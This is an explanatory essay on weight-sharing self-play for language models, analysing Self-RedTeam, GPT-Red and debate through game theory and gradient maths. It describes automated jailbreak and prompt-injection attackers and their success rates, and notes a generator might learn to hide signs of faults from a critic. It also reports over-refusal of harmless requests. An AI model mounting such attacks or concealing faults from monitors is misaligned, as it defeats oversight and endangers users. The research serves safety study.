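# Why zero-sum rewards do not make weight-sharing roles independent

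## One network in two opposed roles

Self-play trains a program by having it compete against itself. Researchers first used it on board games and now also use it on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. In one common version, a single network plays two opposed roles: a generator, which produces an answer, and a critic, which looks for faults in it. Both roles use the same weights (the network's trainable numbers), which is called weight sharing, and differ only in their instructions. The reward is often zero-sum, meaning that one role's gain equals the other's loss.

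When one network plays two roles with opposite rewards, the roles share weights and a training history, so they are less independent than human rivals. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer usually check each other well because they want opposite verdicts and also have separate brains and careers. How much the network's two roles still act as rivals depends on details of the training, so this section describes those first.

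### One round of training

Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, provides an example. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play both attacker and defender. They named the system Self-RedTeam.

1. The trainer draws a seed request from a dataset in which half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
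2. The network receives the seed together with the attacker's instructions, and rewrites it into a prompt that the defender should find hard to handle correctly.
3. The same network, with the same weights, receives that prompt together with the defender's instructions and writes a reply. Each role may reason in private first, and the other role sees only the final text.
4. A separate classifier reads the prompt and the reply and returns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
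5. A fixed rule turns the labels into a score $r$ for the defender. The attacker gets $-r$.
6. The trainer adjusts the weights, using the scores of both roles.

The defender gains reward when its reply is harmless, and additional reward when it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. It loses reward in the opposite cases. Without harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The seeds also let the attacker gain reward by provoking an unnecessary refusal.

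The classifier in step 4 is an outside judge, meaning a separate model, program or person that decides the reward and does not train along with the roles. This judge's standards determine what counts as success in the contest.

*Stratagem* (2026), a paper on training reasoning through games, defines a zero-sum reward as one where $r_0 + r_1 = 0$ for every situation and every pair of moves. Real systems rarely meet this definition exactly. Liu and colleagues also give both roles a small bonus for correctly formatted output, and give the attacker another for keeping a harmful seed harmful and a harmless one harmless. Both roles can collect the formatting bonus in the same round, so their full rewards do not sum to zero, although the part that comes from the contest does.

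In generator-critic terms, the defender is the generator, since it writes the answer, and the attacker is roughly the critic. A critic usually reads a finished answer, whereas the attacker moves first and finds a fault by provoking the defender into making it.

Some systems reverse the mapping and make the generator the attacker. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Its generator makes fakes to fool a critic, the discriminator, which tries to tell them from real data. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares its attacker and defender to this pair, most naturally read with the attacker as the generator. These terms can therefore mislead readers who move between papers. The safest convention is to use "generator" for the role that writes the answer under examination.

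### How a score changes the weights

A score is a single number, and the trainer has to turn it into a change in billions of weights. The usual tool is the policy gradient. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the network, in a given role, would write each possible text. The trainer lets the network write many texts, scores them, and then shifts the weights so that texts with high scores become more likely and texts with low scores become less likely. For a role $P$, either attacker or defender, the direction of the shift is

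$$g_P = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R_P\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_P \mid x_P)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_P$ for everything the role reads, including its instructions, $y_P$ for what it writes, and $R_P$ for its reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_P \mid x_P)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y_P$ more likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many rounds. If the defender writes a harmful reply and scores −1, its half of the round pushes the weights away from that reply. The attacker scores +1 in the same round, and its half pushes the same weights towards writing the prompt that led to the reply again.

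The role-wise gradient $g_P$ is the change in the weights that would raise one role's reward through that role's own output, with the other role's behaviour held fixed. When the roles share weights, the defender's average reward depends on $\theta$ through both the replies and the prompts. Because the two rewards always sum to zero, the full derivatives for the two roles would be exact opposites, and adding them would leave the weights unchanged. Training makes progress only because each role is credited for its own output alone.

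In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) write the update to the shared weights as the sum of the two roles' gradients. The trainer computes the defender's gradient with the attacker held fixed, and the attacker's gradient with the defender held fixed. It then applies their sum to the one set of weights that both roles use, so neither role is held fixed during the update itself.

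Raw scores are a noisy signal, so trainers compare each score with what the role usually gets. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains one model on both sides of two-player games, keeps a separate running average for each role because one side may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. *SPIRAL* also warns that optimising one model for opposing objectives can make training unstable. According to *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models on social games in the same way, a single average for both sides would estimate each of them poorly. Liu and colleagues likewise rescale the attacker's and defender's scores separately, and found this critical for one model to learn from opposite signals. These corrections adjust each role's scores separately, but both roles still share the same weights.

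### Equilibrium and the premise behind it

The reason for expecting anything good from such a contest comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ is the defender's average reward when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$, then the pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is an equilibrium when

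$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D^*)$$

for every alternative $\pi_D$ and every alternative $\pi_A$. The left half means that the defender cannot do better by switching, and the right half means that the attacker cannot push the defender's reward any lower.

In a toy zero-sum game, an attacker picks one of two topics to probe and a defender picks one of the two to guard. The defender gets +1 if they pick the same topic and −1 otherwise. If either player picks each topic half the time, the defender averages 0 whatever the other player does, so it is an equilibrium for both to play this way.

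The minimax value of the game is 0. This is the highest payoff the defender can guarantee itself against any attacker, and also the lowest payoff to which the attacker can hold any defender. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that these two payoffs are equal in every finite zero-sum game if the players can randomise. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a red-teaming game of several turns. The defender loses 1 for a harmful conversation and nothing otherwise, so the value of that game is between −1 and 0.

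All of this assumes that each player can change its strategy without changing the other's. Suppose the defender in the toy game guards the first topic 80% of the time. An attacker free to choose its own strategy would always probe the second topic, and the defender's average would fall to −0.6. But if a single number $p$ sets both choices, the attacker also probes the first topic 80% of the time. It can no longer gain by switching to the second topic, because lowering $p$ shifts the guard there too. The defender's average is now $(2p-1)^2$, which is never negative. At $p = 0.8$ the defender looks fine in self-play, with an average of +0.36, but an outsider who always probed the second topic would still win four rounds out of five.

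No real network links its two roles as tightly as the toy game does. The same weights can behave quite differently under the two sets of instructions, and a large enough network could in principle hold almost any pair of strategies. But the toy game does show why we should look for how much a change in one role also changes the other.

The safety guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for red-teaming games depends on the same premise. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a plain refusal scores 0. They show that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate the defender's reply to every possible prompt as safe. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so at equilibrium the defender must already average −1. But the defender could then get 0 by switching alone to refusing everything,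 which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Each half of that argument changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. The theorem remains true under weight sharing because it applies only once the roles are at an equilibrium. It doesn't establish that training on shared weights leads to one, and Liu and colleagues themselves call exact equilibrium hard to achieve in practice. Even at equilibrium, the model may not be useful, since La Malfa and colleagues show that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium.

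Some trainers enforce the premise directly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains its two players in alternating phases, freezing the defender while the attacker learns and then the reverse. This requires each player to have its own trainable weights. One way to provide them that takes fewer resources is a role adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights that one role uses on top of a frozen base network, usually implemented with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If each role has its own adapter, as in the Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play of La Malfa and colleagues, a training step for the attacker does not change any weights the defender uses.

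### Four senses of "independent"

People who call two roles independent may mean any of four things.

- **Opposed goals.** What is good for one role is bad for the other.
- **Separate updates.** A training step for one role leaves the other role's behaviour as it was.
- **Separate features.** Features are the internal patterns that a network extracts from what it reads, and on which everything it writes depends. If each role has its own, one role may pick up a distinction that the other misses.
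- **Separate training data.** What one role learns from does not depend on what the other role produces.

A zero-sum reward only gives the two players opposed goals. It is a rule about payoffs, and it applies equally whether the players are one network, two networks or two people.

Each of the other senses of independence can fail through a different kind of coupling. Update coupling means that a training step for one role also changes the behaviour of the other. Representational coupling means that both roles use the same internal features, so a distinction missing from those features is missing for both. Distributional coupling means that each role's training data depend on what the other role produces.

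Distributional coupling does not need shared weights. In OpenAI's paper *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker and its several defenders are separate models that train at the same time. The attacker finds a strategy that works, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. Role adapters also leave this coupling in place. La Malfa and colleagues call the remaining dependence between their two roles "purely distributional". Most designers of self-play want this coupling, since a critic that never responded to the generator would amount to a fixed test.

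How much of each connection remains depends on how the designers build the two players.

| | One shared network | Role adapters on an unchanged base | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed goals (under a zero-sum reward) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update coupling | Possible at every step | None through the weights | None through the weights |
| Representational coupling | Full | Large, though each adapter can adjust what its role computes | Depends on the starting point: two copies of one model begin with the same features |
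| Distributional coupling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A critic that shares its weights with the generator could therefore fall short for different reasons. A training update that improves the generator may weaken the critic's attacks as a side effect, which separate adapters would prevent. Or recognizing a fault may require a distinction that the base network never learned, in which case separate adapters on the same base may not help much. We can't tell from the opposite rewards alone which of these couplings matter in practice, or how much.

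## The case for letting opponents share one network

One reason to put two opponents in the same network is to save memory. Training a second model alongside the first would roughly double the memory needed, or force the trainer to keep moving parameters on and off the processors. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for using one model for both roles in Self-RedTeam, because they want researchers with modest hardware to be able to use it.

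They also argue that the model can find and correct its own blind spots if both roles start from the same state. An outside attacker has its own habits, and a defender may only adapt to them.

A single network can in principle behave like any pair of separate ones, and skills learned in one role may help in the other. A critic that shares the generator's weights should also have whatever information those weights encode.

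### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 26,000 seed requests. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, and the rest reach the defender unchanged so that it also trains on plain requests. In the main version, the network also trains on 30,000 ordinary questions, with answers it generated before this training began, because training on the contest alone made it worse at open-ended conversation.

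The most informative comparison is with "defender-only" training, which trains the same model only as a defender, against a fixed set of prompts. The table shows the percentage of attack prompts that led to a harmful reply. Both training methods include the ordinary questions.

| Model | Attack set | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | WildJailbreak | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
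| Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 14B | HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B | HarmBench | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Self-play beats defender-only training by 4.5 to 13.3 points on WildJailbreak. The two methods are nearly level on HarmBench, and self-play is behind by less than a point on DAN for all four models. The plain seed requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so it is the test closest to the training data.

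Self-play's lead is usually larger without the ordinary questions. In that setting, the 14B model's HarmBench rate was 4.6% with self-play and 8.3% with defender-only training. But the self-play model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 36.9 to 21.0, and defender-only training caused a similar drop.

The trained models also did better against automated attackers not used in training. On the 14B model, the success rate of one such attacker, PAIR, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which works over several turns of conversation, was harder to stop, and its success rate fell from 76% to 66%. Some models answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful after training. For Llama 8B, the share answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%.

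When Liu and colleagues removed private reasoning and left out the ordinary questions, Llama 8B answered only 52.8% of such harmless requests, compared with 85.2% when it had private reasoning. Private reasoning made almost no difference on the 14B Qwen model.

The attacker benefited as well. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a defender that never changed, and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker by their main tactic. The most common tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks from the attacker trained against the fixed defender and 29.8% of those from the self-play attacker. They also computed an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution in bits. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, $H$ would be 2 and the effective number 4. The effective number was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

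These results are good evidence that it helps to train against an opponent that keeps learning, but much weaker evidence that the two should share a network, because none of the comparisons includes two separate networks trained against each other. La Malfa and colleagues have since compared Self-RedTeam with separate adapters. Self-play also had half again as much training data as defender-only training, because it included the attacker's prompts. The extra data made the runs without ordinary questions 44–48% longer but required no additional GPU memory.

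### The safety theorem and its fallback

The safety proof of Liu and colleagues relies on the defender being able to fall back on refusing everything, and it covers only the part of the reward that comes from the contest. To connect it to the bonuses for formatting and faithful rewriting, they treat the bonuses as soft versions of rules about which strategies are valid, such as a rule that a defender must not refuse harmless requests. They conclude that the guarantee applies "verbatim" to this restricted game. But the original proof no longer works under that rule, because the rule forbids refusing everything.

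A different fallback repairs the argument. Let $h$ be the points at stake for harmfulness and $f$ the points at stake for correct refusal, both positive. The defender's score from the contest is then:

| | Safe answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $h - f$ | $h + f$ | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless prompt | $h + f$ | $h - f$ | $-h + f$ |

The best score in either row is $h + f$, which the defender earns by refusing a harmful prompt or safely answering a harmless one. Suppose some valid defender always earns this score. A defender that switched to it would earn $h + f$ whatever the attacker sends, so a defender at equilibrium must already average $h + f$. The attacker can't lower that average by choosing other prompts, so the equilibrium defender must earn $h + f$ on every prompt. It is therefore always safe and answers harmless requests, so refusing everything can't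 be an equilibrium strategy.

The repaired proof assumes more than the original did. Any language model can easily refuse everything, but sorting every possible prompt correctly by the judge's standards is much harder, and a model with 3 billion parameters may have no setting of its weights that does it.

The theorem applies only at an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training didn't reach one. In their training curves, the defender's rate of harmless replies to its own attacker settles near 100%, which they take as a sign that training is heading where the theorem predicts. But at an equilibrium, no prompt would draw a harmful reply, and the trained 14B model still replied harmfully to 37.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks. Too little training or too narrow a set of seeds could explain this gap just as well as weight sharing. Still, the gap resembles the toy game, where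 a defender looked fine against its own attacker but lost to an outsider.

The proof requires that the defender can switch strategies while the attacker's strategy stays the same. In a shared network, this is possible only if some other setting of the weights changes the defender's behaviour without changing the attacker's.

### Role labels make any pair of strategies possible

Opponents can in principle share one network if its input includes a label for the current player. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved that a single policy with this label can represent any collection of policies. They call adding the label agent indication.

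The proof is short. Suppose player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a \mid x)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ after observing $x$. Attach the player's number to each observation, so that player $i$ now sees $(x, i)$. Two players can no longer have the same input, even if they observe the same thing. We can therefore define a single policy

$$\pi\big(a \mid (x, i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid x),$$

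which reads the label and does exactly what that player's own policy would have done.

In a language model, each role's instructions serve as the label. With a label, the single number $p$ in the toy game becomes two, $p_A$ and $p_D$, so the attacker can change its choice without changing the guard's. Weight sharing by itself therefore does not rule out any pair of strategies, including an equilibrium pair.

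Labels can make a large difference. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cooperative game with two groups of agents whose actions mean different things. If the agents share a policy that does not properly distinguish them, the best result they can reach gets exponentially worse as their number grows.

Terry and colleagues prove only that a suitable policy exists when labels are used, although they describe their theorem as showing that labels allow convergence to optimal policies. The proof treats a policy as a table in which every entry can have any value, but a real network has a limited number of weights, and changing them to correct one entry usually changes others too. They also tested four ways of marking a player's identity on the screen in five games, and two similar ways seemed to work consistently.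 Four of the five games were cooperative, so the experiments provide little evidence about opponents.

Other work on multi-agent learning suggests that training often fails to find the policies that labels make possible. Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) write in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that plain sharing makes it difficult for agents with different tasks to develop sufficiently different strategies. They instead give each type of agent its own region of the shared network. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), only agents with similar tasks share weights. In the paper's experiments, this often made training more efficient and sometimes led to higher rewards. A language model starts with an advantage over such agents because it already behaves differently under different instructions before self-play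 begins.

Even so, Self-RedTeam shows that training doesn't reliably teach a shared network to refuse as a defender and comply as an attacker, even when the network can do both. Liu and colleagues sampled 4,527 attempts by the Llama 8B attacker to write an attack, and it refused in 25.3% of them. The Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this as the model's safety training leaking into the attacker role through the shared weights. In one comparison, two trained copies of the Llama model received the same seeds. One attacker began refusing around step 200, while the other completed every request.

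It is unclear how much of this leakage comes from sharing during self-play. Llama 8B was already prone to refusing before self-play began, so a separate attacker that started from the same model would have been prone to refusing too. When Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama without its safety behaviour, the attacker refused 7.2% of the time.

### Skills that carry over

A shared network learns from both sides of every game. If playing one side teaches something useful for the other, sharing should make training more efficient, and the skills might help outside the game as well.

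An early attempt with language models, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), used a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unawares, while the defender tries to work out the word. The researchers first trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate games played by GPT-4, then trained it on games against itself of at most five turns. They mixed in ordinary questions and answers to keep it from specialising too much in the game. They tested the model on secret words set aside for evaluation and on general reasoning benchmarks, and reported improvements on the benchmarks.

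*SPIRAL* extends the idea to a collection of two-player zero-sum games. Its designers expect multi-turn games to train the same habits as multi-step reasoning problems, such as tracking context and planning ahead. The current player's role is part of the model's input, as in agent indication.

*SPIRAL* keeps a separate running average of the reward for each role, which matters more when the roles share weights. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 70% of games. The first player's average reward is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A single average over both roles would be 0, so subtracting it would change nothing, and the trainer would give the first player full credit for wins that depend a lot on moving first. With separate averages, a win counts for +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Subtracting an average doesn't change the expected direction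 of the update, but subtracting the right one reduces the noise. In a shared network, noise from one role's games disturbs the weights that both roles use.

The case for sharing depends on skills passing from one role to the other. If practice at a game improves a model's general reasoning, that is a reason to train on games, but it would apply to two separate networks too. Transfer between roles is plausible in tic-tac-toe, where a player who can spot a threat as X can also block it as O. It is also plausible for proofs, since a critic that has learned to notice missing steps might include them when it writes a proof itself.

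The case for sharing is less clear in red-teaming. Disguising a harmful request and recognising a disguised one require much of the same knowledge, but the attacker has to write the kind of text that the defender has to reject. One could therefore argue either way about whether these roles meet the rule of sharing weights only between agents with similar tasks. A direct test would compare one shared network with two separate networks that play the same games and get the same total training. Comparing a model with itself before self-play can't show whether sharing weights helped.

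### Does a copy know what the generator knows?

A critic is most useful when it has at least as much knowledge as the generator. A generator with far more knowledge of chemistry than its critic could make up a reaction without the critic detecting it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed training two AI agents through self-play on a zero-sum debate game. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues argued that in this game it should be harder to lie than to refute a lie. This depends on the opponent recognising the lie, which a copy of the same network seems automatically able to do, because whatever knowledge a debater uses to construct a lie is also in its opponent's weights.

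"AI Safety via Debate" includes a small demonstration of how two equally informed debaters can help a weaker judge. The debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose their moves by search rather than with a trained network, so the demonstration supports debate between equally informed opponents but does not test weight sharing.

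A network's weights hold what it learned during training, such as facts and methods. A critic with the generator's weights therefore has the same knowledge, although its instructions may not draw out all of it. The critic does not automatically have the generator's activations, which are the temporary numbers a network computes while processing a particular text.

Suppose the generator guesses at step five of a proof. While it writes, its activations may contain some sign that the step was a guess. The critic receives only the finished proof and computes its own activations. It may find the gap by checking the step, but sharing weights with the generator doesn't let it see that sign. Self-RedTeam similarly prevents each role from reading the other's private reasoning.

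A designer could close this gap by letting the critic read the generator's activations, or at least its private reasoning. This would help most when the generator has detected a fault but not mentioned it in its answer. But the generator would then lose reward whenever its internal state revealed a fault, so training might teach it to hide the signs of faults instead of fixing them. Sharing activations would also remove much of the remaining separation between the roles. So the claim that "the critic knows everything the generator knows" is reasonable for lasting knowledge, but much weaker for what happened while the generator wrote a particular answer.

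A critic can also get information about its opponent without sharing weights with it. In *GPT-Red*, the attacker can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text.

### GPT-Red and opponents with separate weights

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the largest published safety training run. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red* explicitly states whether the attacker shares weights with its defenders, but the set-up strongly suggests separate models. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of OpenAI's past models. In a smaller controlled experiment, the defender was a smaller model than the attacker, so they could not have been the same network.

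The rewards are also less strictly opposed than in Self-RedTeam. The attacker gets a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defender gets one when it resists the attack and completes the user's original task. If the defender resists the attack but fails at the task, both can go without a reward.

*GPT-Red* found many of the same benefits from self-play as Self-RedTeam. In its controlled experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced attackers that never changed. When OpenAI's researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few tactics. This matches what Liu and colleagues found with a fixed defender, so the greater variety of attacks in self-play probably comes from the changing opponent and doesn't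 require shared weights.

However, in preliminary runs of *GPT-Red* with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to find each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. A single shared network provides only one defender at a time, so Self-RedTeam has no direct equivalent of this variety.

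Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them against its user's wishes. In a replication of a public prompt-injection contest, the finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's post. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure comes from testing the model against the same attacker whose output it trained on. The attacks that people wrote for the contest are a more independent test, and *GPT-Red* reports that none of them worked on GPT-5.6, after a human corrected one grading error.

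OpenAI's practical reason for keeping the attacker separate is that it does not want to release the harmful skills it trained into GPT-Red. This is harder to avoid with a shared network, because the same weights are trained for both attack and defense. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk, particularly for the attacker role. They suggest instructing the released model to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's instructions, running a safety classifier during generation, and requiring users to accept conditions before downloading the model.

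## How shared updates tie the two roles together

With role labels, one network can represent any pair of opposed strategies, but training still has to find a good pair by changing a single set of weights. Update coupling occurs when a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa et al.) argues that this coupling makes the contest collapse. Coupling can make one role worse at its job without the decline showing up in self-play scores. But a full collapse requires the two roles' gradients to cancel almost exactly, which is unlikely when the roles have different instructions.

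### The argument that self-play collapses

La Malfa and colleagues use the same scoring as the safety proof of Liu and colleagues, so the defender's reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a refusal. The attacker gets $-r$. A single policy $\pi_\theta$ writes both the prompt $y_A$ and the reply $y_D$. Written out, the sum of the two roles' gradients is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A)\;-\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big].$$

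In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues minimise a loss that adds together one term for each role, and both terms depend on the same weights. The term for the prompt improves the attack, and the term for the reply improves the defence.

La Malfa and colleagues then ask what happens to the attacker if the trainer takes a step for the defender alone. Let $J_D$ and $J_A$ be the average rewards of the two roles, and let $\eta$ be the size of the step. For a small step, the slope of a function tells us roughly how much the function changes, so

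$$J_A(\theta + \eta\nabla J_D)\;\approx\;J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D.$$

The dot product $\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D$ is positive if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90°, negative if it is more than 90°, and zero if they are at right angles. So an update for the defender can change the attacker's reward even if the trainer makes no update for the attacker.

They then consider the summed update after a single attack. If the defender resists ($r > 0$), the update makes both the safe reply more likely and the prompt less likely. They conclude that the network learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of discovering stronger attacks. If the attack succeeds ($r < 0$), the update reinforces the prompt while also pushing the weights to correct the weakness that let it work. Both changes apply to the same weights at once, so the gradients conflict.

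According to La Malfa and colleagues, the network ends up in a "stagnant middle ground" that compromises both roles. They call this self-consistency, because the network's attacks no longer put pressure on its replies. They accept that sharing weights makes training more stable, but conclude that a proper contest needs two distinct policies.

We can make self-consistency precise by looking at where training stops. At an equilibrium where both players randomise, both role-wise gradients are zero, but training on shared weights stops whenever their *sum* is zero. That could also happen when both roles could still improve a lot but would need exactly opposite changes to the weights.

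### Matching pennies with one shared number

The toy game with two topics, which game theorists call matching pennies, shows that this can happen. Let $a$ be the probability that the attacker probes the first topic, and $d$ the probability that the defender guards it. The defender's average reward is

$$V(a,d) = (2a-1)(2d-1).$$

The defender's role-wise gradient is the slope of $V$ in $d$ with $a$ held fixed, which is $2(2a-1)$. The attacker is rewarded for lowering $V$, so its role-wise gradient is $-2(2d-1)$. If $a$ and $d$ both start at 0.9, the gradients are 1.6 for the defender and −1.6 for the attacker. The defender moves towards guarding the first topic more often, and the attacker moves towards the second.

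Now suppose that a single number $p$ sets both probabilities. The gradients are $2(2p-1)$ and $-2(2p-1)$, which sum to zero for every $p$. Training therefore leaves $p$ where it started, even though the shared player could play the equilibrium at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$, the defender averages 0.64 in self-play, although an independent attacker could hold it to −0.8.

Using separate numbers doesn't completely solve the game. If both players start near the equilibrium and take small gradient steps, $a$ and $d$ circle around it without settling. But whenever the defender favours one topic, the attacker moves towards the other, so the defender loses reward for that weakness during training.

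Players that share a policy without role labels can also do badly when they want the same thing. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a team with an even number $n$ of agents, each of which chooses 0 or 1. The team gets a reward of 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. It gets nothing otherwise. Agents with their own policies can earn 1 every time. If they share one policy and have no labels, every agent chooses 0 with the same probability $q$, and the average reward is

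$$2\,q^{n/2}(1-q)^{n/2}.$$

This is largest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals $2/2^n$. Two agents can therefore get at most half of the best possible reward, four agents an eighth, and ten agents about 0.2%.

No shared policy without role labels can do well in Kuba and colleagues' team game, however we train it. A role label removes this limit, because the policy can then choose 0 for the first half of the team and 1 for the second half. Matching pennies is different because a shared number can represent its equilibrium, but training doesn't find it.

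Kuba and colleagues also tested weight sharing on two simulated robot-control tasks, one with two agents and one with six. With shared weights, their algorithm's training was noisier and settled on worse policies, and performance dropped more with six agents than with two. The shared version still did better than MAPPO, a standard method they used as a baseline.

### What role instructions change

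La Malfa and colleagues' analysis resembles matching pennies with a single number. They set $\pi_A = \pi_D = \pi_\theta$ and explain in a footnote that they omit the roles' seeds and instructions "without loss of generality". But the instructions are the role label, so omitting them loses something important. They conclude that the contest needs two distinct policies, but this doesn't by itself require two sets of weights, because one network with two sets of instructions already has two policies.

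We can extend matching pennies to see how much a label helps. Give the attacker an input vector $x_A$ and the defender an input vector $x_D$, both of length 1. A shared weight vector $w$ sets both probabilities:

$$2a-1 = w\cdot x_A, \qquad 2d-1 = w\cdot x_D.$$

The overlap between the inputs is $c = x_A \cdot x_D$. It is 1 if the inputs are identical. If they are at right angles, it is 0 and neither role's update affects the other.

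Suppose both roles start with the same preference for the first topic, so that $2a-1 = 2d-1 = s$. The defender's role-wise gradient is $s\,x_D$ and the attacker's is $-s\,x_A$. The trainer changes $w$ by $\eta s(x_D - x_A)$, and the defender's preference changes by

$$\eta s\,(x_D - x_A)\cdot x_D = \eta s\,(1-c).$$

The attacker's preference changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With separate weights, each change would have size $\eta s$. Sharing weights multiplies the first step by $1-c$.

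If the inputs differ at all, though, so that their overlap $c$ satisfies $0 \le c < 1$, the two gradients cancel only at the equilibrium, and the roles don't stay stuck elsewhere. With small steps, the roles circle the equilibrium as they would with separate weights, but each full circle takes $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long.

| Overlap $c$ | First step, compared with separate weights | Time for one circle, compared with separate weights |
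|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 0% | Never moves |

Sharing weights slows the roles less overall than the first step suggests. The gradients cancel most when both roles have the same preference, as they do at the start, and cancel less once the roles have moved apart. An overlap of 0.9 therefore cuts the first step by 90% but makes a full circle take only 2.3 times as long.

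The overlap between a language model's roles varies by behaviour, since their instructions may affect some behaviours strongly and others hardly at all. The toy game suggests that sharing weights will usually slow or distort the roles' learning, and will stop it completely only for behaviours that the instructions don't affect.

### What each role gains from a shared step

We can work out the effect of one shared step in any zero-sum game using the same small-step approximation as La Malfa and colleagues' argument, though they don't give the following result.

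Let $V(\theta_A, \theta_D)$ be the defender's average reward when the attacker uses weights $\theta_A$ and the defender uses weights $\theta_D$. In a shared network, both sets of weights equal $\theta$. The defender's role-wise gradient $g_D$ is the slope of $V$ in $\theta_D$, and the attacker's role-wise gradient $g_A$ is *minus* the slope of $V$ in $\theta_A$. Each gradient therefore points in the direction that helps its own role. The trainer changes the shared weights by $\eta(g_A + g_D)$.

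To see whether the defender has improved, we test it against a frozen opponent, a copy of the attacker saved before the step. The defender's average reward against this copy rises by about

$$g_D \cdot \eta(g_A + g_D) = \eta\big(|g_D|^2 + g_A\cdot g_D\big).$$

In the same way, the attacker's average reward against a frozen defender rises by about

$$\eta\big(|g_A|^2 + g_A\cdot g_D\big).$$

With separate weights, the gains would be $\eta|g_D|^2$ and $\eta|g_A|^2$. Update coupling therefore adds the same amount, $\eta\,g_A\cdot g_D$, to both roles' gains. If the gradients conflict, this amount is negative and both roles gain less than they would with separate weights.

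But this amount doesn't appear in the self-play score. When the updated roles play each other, the defender's reward changes by its own gain minus the attacker's gain:

$$\eta\big(|g_D|^2 - |g_A|^2\big).$$

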